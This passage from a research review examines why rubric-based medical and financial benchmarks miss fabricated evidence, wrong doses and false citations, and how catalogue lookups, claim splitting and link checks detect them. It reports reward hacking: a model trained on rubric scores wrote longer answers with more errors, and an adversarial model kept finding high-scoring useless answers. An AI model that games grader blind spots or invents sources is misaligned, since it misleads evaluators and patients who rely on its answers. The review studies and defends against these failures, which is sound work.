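Ties were the most common outcome in every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, against more than eleven in HealthBench, so it is less likely that any of them concerns the altered passage. Grader noise partly explains the cases where the altered answer scored higher. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the HealthBench pairs with the same grader and settings, the outcome changed for 13.1% of them.

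The results behind these averages differ greatly between types of error. The table below shows the HealthBench results for six types, along with the share of reviews in which clinicians thought the error could change care. The last column gives the share of questions whose rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a majority of three models.

| Planted error | Could change care | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | No relevant criterion |
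|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |

Rubrics were good at catching errors that their writers could anticipate. A physician who reads a question about chest pain will probably write a criterion about emergency care, so an answer that under-triages loses points. The same physician is unlikely to list every dose and cut-off that an answer might mention.

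For fabricated evidence, the paired AUROC was 0.516 on HealthBench, 0.501 on LiveMedBench and 0.506 on HealthBench Professional. None of these is distinguishable from chance. In half of their verdicts, reviewers judged these fabrications harmless to patient care, so a defender of rubrics could reasonably argue that the scores should not have changed.

That reply doesn't work for doses and thresholds. Every reviewer who saw one of these errors thought it could change the patient's care, yet the score fell in fewer than one pair in five. This counts against the premise that rubric scores already fall for errors that matter. It is also some evidence against the premise about safety penalties, since HealthBench's negative criteria are supposed to cover dangerous advice. But reviewers judged whether an error could change care, which is not quite the same as whether it could cause harm, and HealthBench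 has no rule like the one in *GAPS* that sets the score to zero for a dangerous dose.

A stronger grader detects planted errors somewhat better. On another set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by a different model, the paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For fabricated evidence alone, it rose from 0.540 to 0.611. Ties were still the most common outcome for every grader.

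A longer rubric also doesn't help unless the additional criteria are relevant. Among pairs that didn't tie, the original answer won 87.8% for the HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria and 67.8% for those with the most. Longer rubrics broke more ties, but many of them in favour of the answer with the error.

### Presence and absence

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation for much of this pattern. It divides criteria into two groups. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, while absence-based criteria require it to be free of something, such as a factual error. The study used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from RubricHub's rubrics, and did the same for HealthBench:

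| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| A topic, item or specific fact appears | 70.6% | 48.9% |
| A disclaimer or safety advice appears | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| The style or format is right | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| The content is factually correct | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| A particular fault is absent | 5.0% | 14.7% |

The first three rows are presence-based and make up 90.2% of the weight in RubricHub's rubrics. General checks for factual errors carry only 3.6%.

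An invented trial usually adds a sentence and removes nothing, so the answer still meets every presence-based criterion it met before. Only an absence-based criterion can lower its score. An under-triage edit, by contrast, replaces the advice to seek emergency care, so the answer no longer contains what the rubric requires. A wrong dose lowers the score if the criterion names the correct dose, but not if it only requires the answer to give one.

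Farrow and colleagues' data fit this account fairly well. Where a rubric had criteria about the altered dose or threshold, those criteria separated the two answers better than chance, with a paired AUROC of 0.616 for doses and 0.638 for thresholds. HealthBench's general criteria, which many questions share, performed at chance for both. Farrow and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sharma, who found that HealthBench scores change a lot when someone negates a sentence but far less when someone adds irrelevant material.

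Having a relevant criterion didn't help rubrics detect fabricated evidence. The models found only 27 such criteria among 364 altered answers, too few to conclude much, and the paired AUROC for those criteria was 0.475. Some of them may have required evidence, and an invented study would meet that requirement as well as a real one.

### What happens when a model trains on rubric scores

A weakness in a rubric matters more if developers train models to score well on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions. GPT-OSS-120B graded each answer against a rubric, and the score was the model's reward. This grader was fairly good, agreeing with a panel of three stronger models on 92.1% of medical criteria.

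The same panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared answers from before and after training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged the answers without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Its average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
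| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the scale for factual correctness, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four errors. After training, the model included more of what the rubrics listed, satisfying 42.5% of the presence-based weight, up from 27.6%. Its success on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, and its answers became almost three times as long.

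When the model satisfied more presence-based criteria on a question, it also tended to make more claims in total, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion that were incorrect hardly changed. The training therefore seems to have made the model say more without making each claim less reliable. Several additional errors in one answer are still a problem for a reader, and the rubric gave them almost no weight.

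A better grader reduced the damage without preventing it. In a parallel run with GPT-4o-mini, a much less accurate grader, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points, against 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. (These figures come from a slightly different comparison than the table.)

These results call for caution because models both wrote the rubrics and served as the panel, and the researchers told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and fabricated references when judging without a rubric. The researchers also didn't train a second model on rubrics with more absence-based weight, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. The drop was smaller on HealthBench questions, where factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36. They note that HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, but those rubrics weren't used in training, so they can't explain why the answers declined less.

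The experiment also puts much more pressure on a rubric than ordinary testing does, so a benchmark that nobody trains on may rank models sensibly despite the same gaps. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, which suggests that designers shouldn't assume nobody will train on theirs.

### High scores for wrong answers

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* contains an audit of how rubrics fail in training when one model writes tasks and rubrics and another learns from them. The researchers collected 12,147 cases from medicine, law, finance, science and consulting in which a judge compared two answers without seeing the rubric and preferred a lower-scoring answer to the one with the highest rubric score. They then had a language model assign each case to a category.

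In about a third of the cases, the winning answer met its criteria but also contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered. One such answer, a report on entering a new market, treated the whole market's revenue as the firm's own and recommended going ahead at once. It scored 0.68, while the better report scored 0.32. In another 29% of the cases, the problem was loose wording, such as a criterion that an answer could meet by mentioning a topic in passing. In 14%, the rubric was wrong, out of date or too strict in requiring one of several defensible conventions. Missing positive criteria accounted for 1% or less, which suggests that writers of such rubrics would gain little by asking for more content.

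Fabricated citations accounted for 10% of the medical cases, but 2% or none in the other fields. In those medical cases, an answer with invented sources scored higher than one the judge thought was better. The percentages describe failures that the researchers searched for, so they don't show how often rubrics reward fabrication in general. A model also wrote all the rubrics, and physicians might have left fewer gaps.

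To repair its rubrics, the system adds criteria that the better answer satisfies and the worse one fails. In one task, an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls needs advice on preventing a stroke. The first rubric missed an error in the patient's stroke risk score and an unjustified low dose of the blood thinner apixaban. After the repair, the average reward for answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

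Repairs like this make rubrics better, and the model trained with them scored 0.533 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 0.506 for one trained without them. But each repair deals with an error that somebody has already found. The adversary was a model instructed to write useless answers that score well, and after the first repair during training, it found a new way to do so in 247 of 293 cases.

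### Criteria written to catch fabrication

If rubrics miss fabricated evidence because they have no criterion for it, designers could add one to every rubric. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of the 13 types of error, with a deduction of 7 points each, and had GPT-4.1 use them to grade the original and altered HealthBench answers.

| Planted error | Flagged in altered answers | Flagged in the originals |
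|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The grader's excellent result on fabricated evidence does not show that a separate penalty is unnecessary, because the grader also flagged most of the real studies it was tested on. Farrow and colleagues took 30 of the altered answers and replaced the invented study with a real one published after 2024. The grader still called 29 of them fabricated, in one case because a study from 2026 was "in the future". With real studies from before 2024, it flagged 8 out of 10.

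The grader was therefore responding to the presence of a specific citation and had little ability to tell whether the study existed. It raised few false alarms on the original answers, probably because they contained few such citations. If a benchmark used the criterion as it stands, a model that cited real recent research would lose 7 points almost every time. Opponents of a separate penalty warn about this perverse outcome, but it occurs just as easily when the penalty is part of the rubric.

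Some targeted criteria were unreliable in other ways. About 45% of the original answers triggered the criterion for failing to ask for information. When the planted error was a wrong treatment, 72.5% of the altered answers also triggered a criterion for some other type of error, so an answer could easily lose 14 points for a single mistake.

Looking up the claims worked better at finding the planted errors. Farrow and colleagues tested a search-based prototype on 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and found that claim unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. It caught all 35 errors that involved fabricated evidence. The grading model was still GPT-4.1, so the improvement came from giving it search results to read.

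However, the prototype also flagged the original text in 55.3% of the pairs. Nobody checked whether those flags were mistakes, and some may have caught real errors by o3. So the experiment shows that the information needed to catch these fabrications is available, but not yet that a benchmark could safely deduct points based on it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Farrow and colleagues planted a single error in an otherwise unchanged answer so that nothing else could affect the score. Natural fabrications may be easier to catch with a rubric, because they can come with other faults. A model that lacks information about a drug might invent both the dose and a trial to support it, and lose points for the dose. Sun's results for SQBench suggest this, since nearly all the answers with a hallucination would have failed for some other reason.

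But that may be less true of the best models, whose answers may have a single fabrication as their only fault. When Farrow and colleagues used answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model, the paired AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.608 for o3. Part of the difference came from length, because errors in longer answers were less likely to lower the score. The median answer was 204 tokens (words or parts of words) for OpenBioLLM-70B and 492 for o3.

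Other methods also provide evidence that rubrics miss fabrications. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Doddapaneni and colleagues planted flaws in good answers and found that model graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time. The training audit found the same gap in the criteria without planting errors, using only answers that a model had produced while trying to earn a high score.

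None of these experiments measures how often models fabricate. Fabricated evidence accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs because an invented study can be added to almost any answer, but a model like o3 may add one far less often than that share suggests. A rubric that misses nearly every fabrication will still give roughly the right average score to a model that seldom fabricates. Such a rubric is least reliable for comparing two models that cover the same content but differ in how much they fabricate.

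## What it takes to check names, numbers and sources

A benchmark can deduct points only for fabrications that somebody finds, and a grader finds more of them when it has evidence to read, as Farrow and colleagues showed with search results. A designer can give the grader a catalogue, a curated list of what exists in a field, in which to look up each name and number. Another way is to find the passage that should support each claim and compare the two.

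### Looking names up in a catalogue

Suppose an answer says that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, that acetaminophen is an opioid, and that a newer drug called Velparinol works faster. The last drug is invented. A checker with a catalogue of medicines would work through the answer like this:

1. Extract each name, together with what the answer says about it.
2. Normalise the names, so that "Tylenol", "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" all lead to the same entry.
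3. Look up each name. Velparinol has no entry, so the checker flags it as a possible fabrication.
4. Compare the attributes. The entry for paracetamol describes a non-opioid painkiller, so the claim about opioids is false even though the drug is real.

Normalising names is difficult because loose matching catches variant spellings but can also pass an invented name that shares words with a real one. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, although it matches names against retrieved passages rather than a catalogue. Its method removes capitals, punctuation and articles, then scores how many words two names share and how close they are in meaning. To catch false matches, it repeats the comparison without the best-matching passage, and again after stripping out symbols and spacing.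 If the match then weakens sharply, the method treats it as accidental.

Checking a name against a list is more reliable when the list is more complete. In a closed field, such as the medicines licensed in one country, a name missing from an up-to-date register is probably wrong. But the name of a clinical trial or start-up company may be missing simply because it is new or obscure.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks answers against Wikidata, a public database that had about 118 million entities in August 2025. A program picks an entity at random, such as the actor Robin Williams, and prompts a model for a 200-word overview that includes three facts, such as his occupation, birthplace and children. An entity filter then compares the answer with the Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning and 30% to shared words. If the combined score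 is too low, the program classes the entity as unknown to the model. Otherwise it checks the three facts against Wikidata. Human judgement agreed with the filter 79.19% of the time and with the fact check 87.74% of the time.

Large proprietary models failed the filter in 11.91% of the answers they attempted, compared with 54.75% for the smallest models. But about 40% of the larger models' answers still had one of the three facts wrong or missing. The attribute check therefore matters more than the lookup for strong models, because their typical error is a real name with a false detail.

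Checking answers is easier in *KGHaluBench* than in a benchmark of advice, because the program chooses the entity and so already has the right entry to check against. It also checks only the facts it asked for. An overview could get all three right, add an award that Williams never won, and still receive full marks. Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata covers topics, cultures and languages unevenly. A benchmark that deducted points for every unlisted name would therefore penalise models for mentioning real people and places that the database omits.

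### Inventing the world or the names

A benchmark designer can get a complete catalogue of facts by inventing them all. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, a test of systems that answer from company documents, which uses this approach. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then writes the documents from templates. The database therefore holds every fact in that world, including which clauses a lease lacks. If a question is about something that doesn't exist, a program can mark any invented answer wrong without a grading model.

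The invented world has to be coherent. If the program wrote each document independently, an employee might have a different manager in every file, and nobody could say which manager had written the most evaluations.

Roig tested 33 models and found that some were good at finding facts in the documents but still made up facts that weren't there. This is evidence against using a score for correct content to measure fabrication. But RIKER can't show whether a model gives sound medical advice, because its facts are true only in the simulated world. Roig presents a good result as necessary but not sufficient for real use.

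For their NonExistentRefusal test, Bang and colleagues invent only the names of things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and ask models about them. Outsiders can't be sure what a model's training data contains, but no model can have learned about something just invented. Any confident description is a fabrication, so the grader only has to check whether the model declined to give one. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

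Someone still has to search the web for each invented name, because a real bookstore, for example, may share it. This is much less work than checking every detail of every answer. But the test only measures how a model responds when a user mentions something nonexistent, so a model could pass it and still invent a trial unprompted.

### What a number refers to

A number can be checked only together with what it measures. For a healthy adult, 4 grams of paracetamol is the correct daily maximum but a dangerous single dose. *MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to extract measurements from scientific papers, treats a measurement as a quantity with a unit, any modifier, the thing measured and the property measured. Models invent values, attach real values to the wrong thing and drop qualifiers. Comparing digits can catch only the invented values.

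The clearest evidence comes from finance. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) put 540 questions about company filings to three models. One question asked how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of a single firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only searched the filings for "256" would have accepted the answer.

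Their scorer therefore checks the value and then what the number refers to, which they call its binding. The models made errors in every part of the binding:

| What has to match | Example of a correctly copied number used wrongly |
|---|---|
| Entity and scope | One firm's 256 shares, given as the whole group's holding |
| Concept | Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within a year ($4,892 million), given as its current debt ($4,955 million) |
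| Period | Microsoft debt from a first-quarter report ($7,832 million), given for the end of the fiscal year ($9,227 million) |
| Unit | A JPMorgan pay figure of $542, read as thousands of dollars and given as $0.54 million |

Depending on the model, 95.2% to 99.0% of claims passed the value check and 84.6% to 94.7% passed the binding check. On questions about a group's combined holdings, about 91% of claims passed the value check but fewer than half passed the binding check, though these questions cover only nine groups.

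A checker sometimes needs information that the document doesn't contain. Investment managers reported their holdings to the US regulator in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023, and have reported them in dollars since. A holding listed as 5,000 could therefore be worth $5 million or $5,000, depending on when the manager filed the form. *FinVerify* (2026) points out that general-purpose claim checkers compare text with retrieved passages but don't explicitly check reporting periods, units or accounting relationships.

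Reference answers for numbers also take a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues wrote 216 rules, and for 194 of them another reasonable choice would have changed some of the answers. They also fixed 18 kinds of error in their scorer, which raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that passed the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change to the model's answers. If they had deducted points using the early version, roughly four out of five deductions would have been scoring errors. An expert review of the final version still found that about 20% of its binding failures and 5% of its passes were wrong.

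### Splitting an answer into claims

Checking an answer against sources means checking its claims as well as its names. For example, a checker would split the sentence "Paracetamol is safe up to 4 grams a day, as a trial of 3,412 patients confirmed" into claims about the safe limit, the trial's existence and the trial's finding. The checker would then look for a relevant passage for each claim and label the claim supported, contradicted or not found. A medical guideline would support the limit, but a search for the trial would return nothing.

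FActScore (2023) popularised this approach by splitting generated biographies into single facts and reporting the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web searches so that it could check claims on any subject. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) explains that both are slow on long answers, because one sentence can yield tens of claims and each may need several searches.

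The passage can come from the web, documents the designer supplied, the sources the model cites or, as in *AgenticFinBench*, an agent's own log.

"Not found" is the hardest label to act on, because it covers both inventions and true statements that the evidence doesn't mention. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 900 short answers by three small models to questions with brief reference answers. A human annotator marked an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail, and could look things up when the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.808.

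Seven language models then graded the same answers under different instructions. A strict instruction told them to flag anything the reference did not support. A narrower one told them to flag only contradictions and false details. These are the combined results for four of the graders:

| Grader | Acceptable answers flagged, strict (of 499) | Acceptable answers flagged, narrower (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed, strict (of 401) | Hallucinated answers missed, narrower (of 401) |
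|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the acceptable answers. Many of these false alarms came from true details that the short reference left out. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

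All four graders missed more hallucinations under the narrower instruction, and the small Llama model missed most of them. For a benchmark of advice, the narrower instruction still seems better with a strong grader, because good advice contains many true details that no reference will list. The strict instruction may be right for summarising a patient's record, since a summary shouldn't add anything.

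### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim

Software can check well whether a cited source exists, by testing whether its identifier or address leads to a matching record, but it is worse at checking whether the source supports a claim. For that, someone has to find the relevant passage and interpret it. A trial in children may not support a claim about adults, and a paper can support only half of a sentence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes judging whether cited evidence supports a claim as harder than judging whether the claim is true.

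In *EvidenceAgentBench*, agents search medical databases, and software records the identifier of every paper the searches return. If an answer cites an identifier that isn't on that list, the software applies a 6-point penalty, which outweighs the 5 points for giving both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect. The developer used software because, in a pilot, a model grader had sometimes applied the penalty wrongly and sometimes missed it. In the main test, the software found such citations in 8 of 780 runs.

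This check is reliable because it tests only whether the agent retrieved the paper. It therefore gives the same result for an invented paper as for a real one that the agent remembered without retrieving. That is fair in a test of literature searching, but a benchmark of ordinary chatbot answers would need to look up the paper to see whether it exists.

The same benchmark deducts 4 points for citing a retrieved paper that is irrelevant to the question, and a model has to judge relevance. On the same 169 answers, one grader applied the penalty in 1% of cases, another in 5% and a third in 43%. The choice of grader also affected the ranking. On the main test, the 1% grader's scores were too close to rank any two agents, while the 43% grader's were far enough apart to rank three pairs.

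A similar check can test whether a cited web address exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tried to load the pages that ten models and research agents had cited. When a page failed to load, the study looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an online archive of old web pages. It classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% appeared never to have existed.

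Checking dead links against the archive makes a large difference for some systems. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once been real, so a deduction for every dead link would mostly have penalised the agent for pages that later disappeared. The archive is incomplete, though, and a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated. Some sites also block automated visitors. In a later experiment, the checking tool returned "unknown" for 10% to 20% of addresses. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 of these in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so a benchmark should not count "unknown" as fabrication.

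The link-checking tool is only 83 lines of code, and models can use it themselves. With it, GPT-5.1 reduced its dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%. This helps users, but checking whether links work will become less informative as developers adopt such tools, because a model can replace a dead link with a live one that supports the claim no better.

Live links often fail in exactly this way. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page. Model graders then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Results for four of the models were:

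| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A check of links alone would have put GPT-5.4 first. The last column probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the graders failed a sentence if the page didn't mention its facts or if they were uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the model might not have meant the source to cover them all. The gap between the columns is still too large to ignore, and it grew when GPT-5.4 did more research. The share of supported citations fell from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150, while nearly all the links still worked.

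### How often checkers are wrong

Obeso and colleagues tested a fact checker on long answers. It used Claude 4 Sonnet to search the web for each name, date and citation, and label it supported, not supported or lacking enough information. A human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The checker found 80.6% of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

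Current models may do better than this 2025 checker. However, Wikipedia's subjects are unusually easy to search for, so false alarms could be more common on specialist topics. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a hallucination, so true but obscure claims could be counted as hallucinations too.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows that a good rubric grader can be a bad fabrication detector. MAM-AI is a prototype assistant that uses medical guidelines to answer questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. For rubric scores, Ren compared five graders with physicians and chose gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of marking criteria as met was closest to theirs. But the same model failed Ren's pre-specified validation for detecting hallucinations because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

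Ren then used Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations. Three models each answered 2,989 questions under three different prompts, with the correct guideline passages supplied. Only 36% to 57% of the answers Lynx flagged contained a real hallucination. With the smallest prompt, for example, the flagged answers from the model chosen for the app included 79 real hallucinations, 63 omissions and 27 refusals. GPT-5 reread every flagged answer to remove the false alarms, leaving confirmed hallucination rates of 0.97% to 6.72%.

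A second pass like this can't recover hallucinations that the detector missed. To estimate how many there were, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 unflagged answers from each combination of model and prompt, and extrapolated to the rest. One combination, which used the large model Qwen3.5-397B, had the lowest confirmed hallucination rate, 0.97%, but an estimated rate of 96.0%. Ren rejects the higher figure because the model wrote long answers, and GPT-5 counted sound medical statements as unsupported if the supplied passages didn't contain them. That explanation is convincing, but the true number of missed hallucinations is still unknown.

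### When false alarms outnumber fabrications

When fabrications are rare, most of the details that even a fairly accurate checker flags can be real. If a model writes 1,000 names, dates and citations and fabricates 20 of them, a checker that performs like the one in Obeso and colleagues' test would catch about 16 of the fabrications. It would also flag 15.8% of the 980 real details, or about 155. Only 16 of its 171 flags, or 9%, would be correct.

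In general, let $p$ be the share of details that are fabricated, $r$ the share of fabrications the checker catches, and $f$ the share of real details it flags. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

With $r = 0.806$ and $f = 0.158$, the results for 1,000 details are:

| Details fabricated | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
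| 1% | 8 | 156 | 5% |
| 2% | 16 | 155 | 9% |
| 5% | 40 | 150 | 21% |
| 10% | 81 | 142 | 36% |
| 20% | 161 | 126 | 56% |

False alarms outnumber real catches when fewer than about 16% of the details are fabricated. This gets worse as models improve, because $p$ falls while $f$ stays the same.

At that false-alarm rate, an answer with 30 details and no fabrications would get almost five false alarms on average. If the false alarms were independent, more than 99% of such answers would have at least one, so a flat penalty for any flagged detail would affect nearly all of them. The checker would also barely separate good models from bad ones. It would flag 16.4% of the details from a model that fabricates 1% of them, and 17.7% from a model that fabricates 3%.

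A second pass helps a lot. If it removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real catches, the 2% example would end with about 15 false alarms and 15 real catches. The share of deductions that were correct would rise from 9% to about half, but the rest would still be mistakes.

A designer who only wants an average rate can correct for the checker's errors:

$$\text{estimated } p = \frac{\text{share of details flagged} - f}{r - f}$$

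In the 2% example, the checker flags 17.1% of details, and the formula recovers the 2%. But this works only if $r$ and $f$ are the same for every model. If one model wrote about more obscure subjects and its true $f$ were 17%, the formula would give it a fabrication rate of 3.8%, almost double the true 2%. Ren's 96% is a warning about the same kind of problem, since the judge's errors depended on answer length.

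Checking names against a catalogue can wrongly flag real names as invented, even if the catalogue is nearly complete. Suppose a catalogue contains 98% of the real names in its field, and a model writes 1,000 names, of which 20 are invented. All 20 will be missing from the catalogue, but so will about 20 of the real names, so about half of the names flagged as invented would be real.

### Cost, upkeep and the benchmarks each check suits

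The checks differ mainly in when a designer has to do the work:

| Check | Work in advance | Work for each answer | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue lookup | Compile entries, aliases and attributes | Extract the names and look them up | Add new entities and correct old entries |
| Simulated world | Write the database, templates and questions | A program compares the answer with the database | Generate a new world if the old one leaks |
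| Existence of a source | Very little | One or two requests per citation | Very little |
| Support from a supplied or cited source | Write and validate the rules for each label | A grader reads a passage for each claim | Keep copies of the sources |
| Support from anywhere on the web | Write and validate the rules for each label | Several searches and model calls per claim | Repeat the validation as search results change |

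A catalogue makes most sense when many answers draw on the same closed set of entities, as with questions about licensed medicines or listed companies. The work of building it is then spread over every model tested. For financial figures, each entry needs a period and a unit as well as a value. Zhu and colleagues also used a fixed snapshot of 2,163 documents, so that a company's later correction couldn't change an old answer's score. A snapshot keeps scores repeatable but rules out questions about anything more recent.

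Checking answers against sources works well when the designer knows where the facts should come from, as in summarising a patient's record or writing a research report with citations. A simulated world works well for testing document systems before a company uses them on real files, especially if the company can't share those files with outside graders.

Benchmark designers may eventually need fewer open web searches, because they could search only for details that a classifier flags as likely fabrications. Obeso and colleagues used their search-based labels to train small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag such details as the text appears. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best version scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an established method based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.71. The classifiers need access to a model's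 internals, but a classifier trained on one model can also detect hallucinations in another model's text.

Open-ended health advice is the hardest case, because an answer can mention almost anything and often cites no sources. A benchmark like HealthBench could combine several checks. Software could test whether every cited source exists, and the designer could check drug names and doses against a medicines register. For everything else, the designer could audit a random sample of answers. At 30 claims per answer, a sample of 200 answers would take 6,000 searches instead of 150,000 for the full set, and a clinician could feasibly review the flagged claims before the designer published a fabrication rate.

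## Charging each error once, and what an audit does to rankings

After a checker confirms that a claim is false, a designer still has to decide how many points to deduct, because the rubric may already have deducted some. Opponents of a separate hallucination penalty object that it deducts points for the same error twice. *AgenticFinBench*, the benchmark of financial agents, is a good test of that objection because NashNova Research scored the same answers with and without a claim audit, under a rule that penalises each error only once.

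### How one error gets charged twice

Double counting can happen even without a hallucination penalty. In the haemophilia case from HealthBench, the answer lost 20 points on a 25-point rubric for the missing call for help, because it failed one criterion and triggered another. Counting the omission once would raise the score from −0.12 to 0.28.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found the same fault in their own automatic grader, which marks competition proofs from 0 to 7. They read 50 solutions on which its scores differed from the experts' by at least two points. In some, the grader had taken off marks at several checkpoints for one conceptual error and then taken off more for a "major error", which could reduce a proof with real progress to 0.

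Rubric writers usually try to prevent double penalties. Both *Chasing the Tail* (2025) and *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) instruct them not to penalise the same error under two criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a model marks each new criterion as overlapping if existing ones cover at least 70% of its meaning. Overlap can also inflate a score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes a case in which the worse answer scored higher because it received credit for the same recommendation under several overlapping criteria.

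*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models write criteria from several roles and leaves in any overlap short of exact duplicates, because a requirement that several roles come up with independently is probably important. That seems reasonable, but a designer who thinks a requirement is important can give it a larger weight, which readers can see and dispute.

Editing the rubric can't remove all double counting, because one mistake can fail several criteria. For example, an error in a company's profit can also make the valuation based on it wrong. A claim audit then adds another penalty for an error that the rubric's writers didn't know about. These overlaps appear only in a finished answer, so *AgenticFinBench* removes them when it scores the answer.

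### From claims to a score

The tasks come from real requests, such as whether Nvidia's share price can keep rising if its price-to-earnings ratio doesn't, and have no reference answers. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, drafted a rubric for each task from the question alone. Positive criteria total 100 points. Negative criteria remove 12 points for a major error, 25 for a critical one and 80 for one that reverses the question's central concept.

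The audit then checks every claim except forecasts and opinions, first against the trace of the agent's tool use and then, if the trace isn't enough, against outside evidence. Each claim gets one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Does the trace support it? | What does the evidence show? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Anything | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970, as in the reading notes the agent retrieved (the book they summarise gives about 2.5%) |
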